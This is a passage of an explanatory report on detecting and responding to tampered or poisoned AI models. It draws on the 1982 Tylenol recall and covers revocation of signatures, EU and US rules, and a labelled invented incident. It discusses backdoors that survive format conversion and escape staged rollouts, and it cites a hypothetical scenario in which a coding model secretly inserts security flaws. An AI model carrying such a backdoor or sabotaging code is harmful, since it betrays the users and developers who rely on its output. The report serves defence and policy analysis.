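Companies had begun to comply by the time enforcement started. Zhipu AI's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). But users can easily delete the disclaimer from pasted text, and deleting an ordinary label leaves no trace.

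#### Models that people run themselves

All these duties are easiest to enforce against a company that runs the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the user's software does the sampling. Someone who downloads the model can switch off a watermark like SynthID-Text by using different software, without changing the weights, so the developer's signature on the model would still be valid.

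California's act is meant to reach some of these models through the websites that distribute them. National Law Review reports that the act covers sites where Californians can download a generative AI system's source code or weights, a description that fits Hugging Face. Such a site can check whether a model comes with marking software, but it can't make people use that software on their own computers.

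## Respond when a check fails and decide who is responsible

A sign of tampering protects people only if someone acts on it by withdrawing the product and warning those who already have it. The makers of Tylenol did this in 1982 and expanded their recall nationwide less than a week after they heard of the first deaths.

### The Tylenol recall

Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil made Tylenol, learned of the poisonings from a Chicago newspaper reporter on the morning of 30 September 1982. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) describes how McNeil's managers covered an office wall with paper and drew arrows between victims, lot numbers, shops and delivery routes.

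The recall grew as they learned more. The dates below come from FDA commissioner Arthur Hull Hayes's testimony to Congress, preserved in a file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983).

| Date | What the company withdrew | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | One lot, nationwide | The first deaths |
| 1 October | A second lot nationwide, and all Extra-Strength capsules in the Chicago area | Another death, linked to the second lot |
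| 5 October | All Tylenol capsules, nationwide | Strychnine in a bottle in California |

The FBI and the FDA at first advised against a national recall, according to Moore. The FBI thought a recall would show the poisoner that one person could cripple a large company, and the FDA feared it would cause more anxiety than it relieved. The California case, apparently a copycat crime, changed the FDA's mind.

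Lot numbers also helped investigators work out where the tampering happened. The poisoned capsules came from factories in Pennsylvania and Texas, so a poisoner inside the company would have needed access to both. FDA chemists found that a capsule starts to break down six or seven days after cyanide goes into it. The poisoned capsules they examined were only beginning to break down, although the first two lots had left for Chicago in mid-August. Hayes concluded that someone had tampered with the capsules after they left the factories, most likely in the shops.

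The recall covered about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million. Behof (1982), in the Chicago Sun-Times, put the number recalled and destroyed at 22 million. Some of the difference may be bottles that were never returned. Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, later said many customers and shops had not wanted to return theirs, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

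The company estimated the recall's cost at $100 million before tax, mostly for buying bottles back and shipping them for disposal. On 11 November, six weeks after the first call, it presented a new package with glued carton flaps, a plastic band around the cap and neck, and a foil seal under the cap. The new packaging cost 2.4 cents per bottle, so using it on all 31 million bottles would have cost about $744,000, less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of the recall.

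In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking poisoned Tylenol capsules. This time Johnson & Johnson recalled capsules only from the county where the poisoned bottles were found. It asked shops elsewhere to stop selling the capsules and store them. Burke saw little value in a national recall because the company did not know how to improve the package.

Both responses relied on lot numbers, a known network of shops and the fact that a bottle can be in only one place, so nobody could swallow its contents once a shop had sent it back. A hash identifies a model more precisely than a lot number identifies a bottle, because all files with the same hash are identical, while a poisoned lot still contained many safe bottles. But each download creates another copy of the model, and nobody has a complete list of the copies.

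### What to do when a model fails a check

An organisation that finds a tampered model can adapt the Tylenol response:

1. **Quarantine the model.** Stop every server that runs it and block its hash elsewhere. The hub should stop downloads but keep the files.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the files, the signature and the access records, then hash the copies and note who holds them. If the weights changed only in memory, restarting the server before copying them destroys the evidence.
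3. **Compare the model with a reference copy**, kept somewhere the attacker could not reach. The hashes show which files differ, and subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the weights changed.
4. **Revoke the signature**, if the tampered model has a valid one.
5. **Warn users**, giving the bad hashes and the times when the files were available.
6. **Trace derivatives**, using conversion records first and ancestry tests where there are none.
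7. **Restore a version known to be good.**

The first warning should go out as soon as the model is quarantined. In 1982 the FDA told people to stop taking Tylenol capsules on the day the deaths became public, long before its chemists had finished testing.

The right way to revoke a signature depends on how the tampering happened:

| What happened | Does the signature check pass? | What the publisher should revoke |
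|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the files after signing | No | Nothing, because the signature never covered the altered files |
| A thief signed a model with the publisher's key or account | Yes | Every signature from that key or account since the theft |
| The publisher unknowingly signed a poisoned model | Yes | That release only, because the key is still safe |

To revoke a Sigstore signature, the publisher has to issue a signed list of hashes that users should no longer accept, and the loading software has to check it. Cancelling the certificate isn't enough, because it expires within minutes anyway and the log keeps its entries permanently. An attacker could hide a newly added hash by supplying an old copy of the list, so each list needs an expiry date. Software that requires a current list will then refuse to load models on a computer that stays offline for too long.

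### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company publishes an open model called Heron and signs it through a staff account. At 02:40 on a Monday, a thief who has taken over the account signs and uploads an altered version 2.1.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The publisher's monitoring program reports a log entry for version 2.1. Nobody on the staff made it. |
| 09:15 | The publisher locks the account and cancels its access tokens. At the publisher's request, the hub blocks downloads of 2.1 but keeps the files. |
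| 09:30 | The publisher tells users to stop running version 2.1. |
| 10:00 | An engineer copies and hashes the altered files, the log entry, and the login and upload records. |
| 11:00 | The engineer compares 2.1 with an offline copy of version 2.0. The weights match, but the chat template has eight extra lines that add a harmful link to some answers. |
| 12:00 | The publisher issues a signed list of the bad hashes and a fuller warning that covers downloads between 02:40 and 09:15. |
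| 14:00 | The hub finds six conversions and two fine-tunes based on 2.1. It flags them, and the publisher contacts their owners. |
| 17:00 | The publisher releases the files from version 2.0 again as version 2.2, signed through a new account. |

The new version number matters because many programs automatically install the highest number and would not go back to 2.0 by themselves.

The publisher was lucky that the thief changed only the template, which an engineer could read. If the thief had altered the weights, the comparison would have shown which ones, but finding out what the change did could have taken weeks. The publisher would still have known enough to withdraw the model.

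The hub recorded 1,900 downloads of version 2.1. The publisher can't tell how many of those copies are still in use, or whether their owners saw the warning.

### Why faults persist in open models

Faults in real open models spread in ways that a warning on the model's own page does not reach. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models in four places:

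| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 185 packages from projects that mention a flagged model |
| Derived models | 419 models built on 136 of the flagged ones |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 applications that refer to a flagged model |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications. Other people had built 24 models from it. Only four of those had moved to a safer file format, although the original was flagged for code that could run while the file loaded.

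Some of these numbers make the danger look greater than it is. The model with the most references was a test file that developers use to check their software, and a reference in code does not prove that anyone runs the model. The study also missed other copies, partly because it relied on publishers to declare which model they had started from.

The study did not cover data poisoning, which would probably be harder to clean up. Converting a model to a safer file format removes hidden code but leaves the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them. The owner of each derived model would have to rebuild it from a sound original, and some owners may have stopped maintaining their models years ago.

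### Replacing a hosted model

A company that hosts its own model can replace it centrally, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but tampering also reaches every customer at once.

A provider can limit the damage by introducing each new version gradually. If it sends 1 percent of requests to the new version for the first day, an obvious fault affects few customers, and staff can compare the two versions' answers. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger would probably still go unnoticed.

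Restoring the previous version works only if that version is sound. If poisoned data entered the training set a year ago, every version trained since then may be affected.

Replacing the model also doesn't fix the work it has already done. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a popular coding model secretly adds security flaws to American software. The developer discovers the tampering after nine months, and companies have to treat every system updated in that time as compromised. Providers should therefore record which version produced each answer, and customers should record which of their files a model wrote. Customers could then limit their search to work from the affected version.

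### Who has which duty in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with poisoning most directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against attacks on training data and pre-trained components. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

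Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must protect the models against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to check training data for signs of tampering and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

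The July amendments also refer to AI Office decisions to withdraw or recall an AI system. Such a decision could stop a company from supplying an open model but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw. The law firm Freshfields says a severe incident includes one that could lead to malicious code entering a product.

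According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act applies to software that users run on their own devices, but generally not to a service they reach only through a web browser. It therefore covers a phone app with a built-in model but not an ordinary chatbot website. Whether it covers a weights file on its own is less certain, because the file does nothing until another program runs it. The Act also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

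A company that builds a product from other people's components is the manufacturer of the whole product. Suppose an app maker included Heron 2.1 in an app for European customers and learned at noon on Monday that the altered template was affecting those customers. Its first warning would be due by noon on Tuesday and its full notification by noon on Thursday. This reporting duty also applies to older products, according to NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from Ireland's cybersecurity agency.

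Manufacturers that find a flaw in a component must also tell its maintainer. Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty does not apply if the component no longer has a maintainer. That could easily be true of a small fine-tuned model. Open-source stewards, such as foundations that support free software, must report only to the extent that they are involved in a product's development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

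From December 2027, the Act will also require products to protect programs and data from unauthorised changes and to report corruption. This is close to a general rule on tamper evidence for software.

#### United States

Most US rules on model integrity are voluntary or apply to a narrow group. NIST's guidance on poisoning has no legal force by itself, but a government agency can require similar measures in a supplier's contract. The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 required the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against data poisoning.

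California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. They must also report an unauthorised change to a model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to the attacker, not the developer. It bans intentional, unauthorised damage to computers, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data. Someone who broke into a hub and replaced a model would very likely commit a crime under this law. Posting poisoned text on one's own website is a harder case, because the developer's software collects the text from there. The Federal Anti-Tampering Act would probably not apply, since it was written for goods that people consume or use up.

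| Rule | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: protection against poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55: security and incident reports | Developers of the most capable models | Binding |
| EU general-purpose code | Companies that sign it | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Manufacturers | Binding since September 2026 |
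| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design | Manufacturers | Binding from December 2027 |
| NIST guidance | Anyone who adopts it | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Everyone | Binding |

### Should the law require signing and checking?

None of the rules in the table specifically requires developers to sign models or users to check signatures. One argument for a legal duty is that developers often leave optional protections unused. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places in public code where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could run hidden code. In 261 of them, the developer had omitted or turned off a safeguard that the loading function offered, and in the other 272 the function had no such safeguard. The researchers counted only unsafe uses, so the figures do not show how many developers use the safeguards properly.

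A legal duty would also make signing common enough for software to reject unsigned models.

The administrative work would burden small publishers most, and a student might stop sharing fine-tuned models. Exempting non-commercial publishers would avoid this, but attackers could claim the same exemption by opening a free account.

A reasonable compromise would be to accept automatic signing by the hub, which would require almost nothing of the student but protect less against an intruder at the hub.

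Another objection is that a law could lock developers into one technology. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most digital signature methods in use today, and a law that named one of them might delay its replacement. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying the result, for example that software must refuse any model whose files differ from the signed release.

Regulators could test each loading program by giving it a set of altered models and counting how many it rejected. This would be much easier than testing medicine packages against the performance standard that the FDA rejected, because no one would have to recruit shoppers.

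False assurance is harder to prevent, because people may take "signed" to mean "safe". Behof reports that in 1982, 75 percent of regular Tylenol customers told the company they would buy the medicine in a tamper-resistant container. The company then sold capsules in its new triple-sealed package, but the 1986 death still occurred. A law could at least allow a hub to write "unchanged since Meta signed it" but not "verified safe".

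There is a stronger case for requiring checks than for requiring signatures alone, because software that rejects unsigned models gives publishers a reason to sign. Nguyen and colleagues found that many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models, so the checks would not need to be added to every program separately.

Lawmakers could begin with commercial products and government purchases, where a company is already responsible for what it supplies. Extending the duty to volunteers who maintain free software for loading models would be riskier, since they might abandon the work rather than accept legal liability.

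### Sharing reports of tampering

When one company discovers a poisoned model, others can avoid it only if they hear about it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an information-sharing centre where leading AI developers and national security agencies could exchange warnings. They also propose exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models and intelligence staff test the developers' defences. They think market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in this work.

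A confidential centre could encourage companies to admit attacks they would otherwise hide. But it would do little for a small business that runs a derived model and does not belong to the centre. The EU's reporting platform is open to a much wider range of companies, though it sends their reports mainly to public authorities, which can delay passing them on for security reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend public, machine-readable records of model flaws. Existing tools for conventional software check a project's components against lists of known flaws and warn the developer about any matches. For models, a record would also need to link the faulty original to its conversions and fine-tunes. Download software could then warn the user, or ask for approval, before fetching any of them.

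Any reporting system will also receive mistaken reports. By 15 October 1982, the FDA had received more than 150 reports of deaths or illnesses that people thought might be connected with Tylenol. It investigated all of them and could not link any later case to contaminated capsules. Chemists could test a suspect capsule for cyanide, but an expert might spend days investigating an equivalent report about a model without reaching a conclusion.
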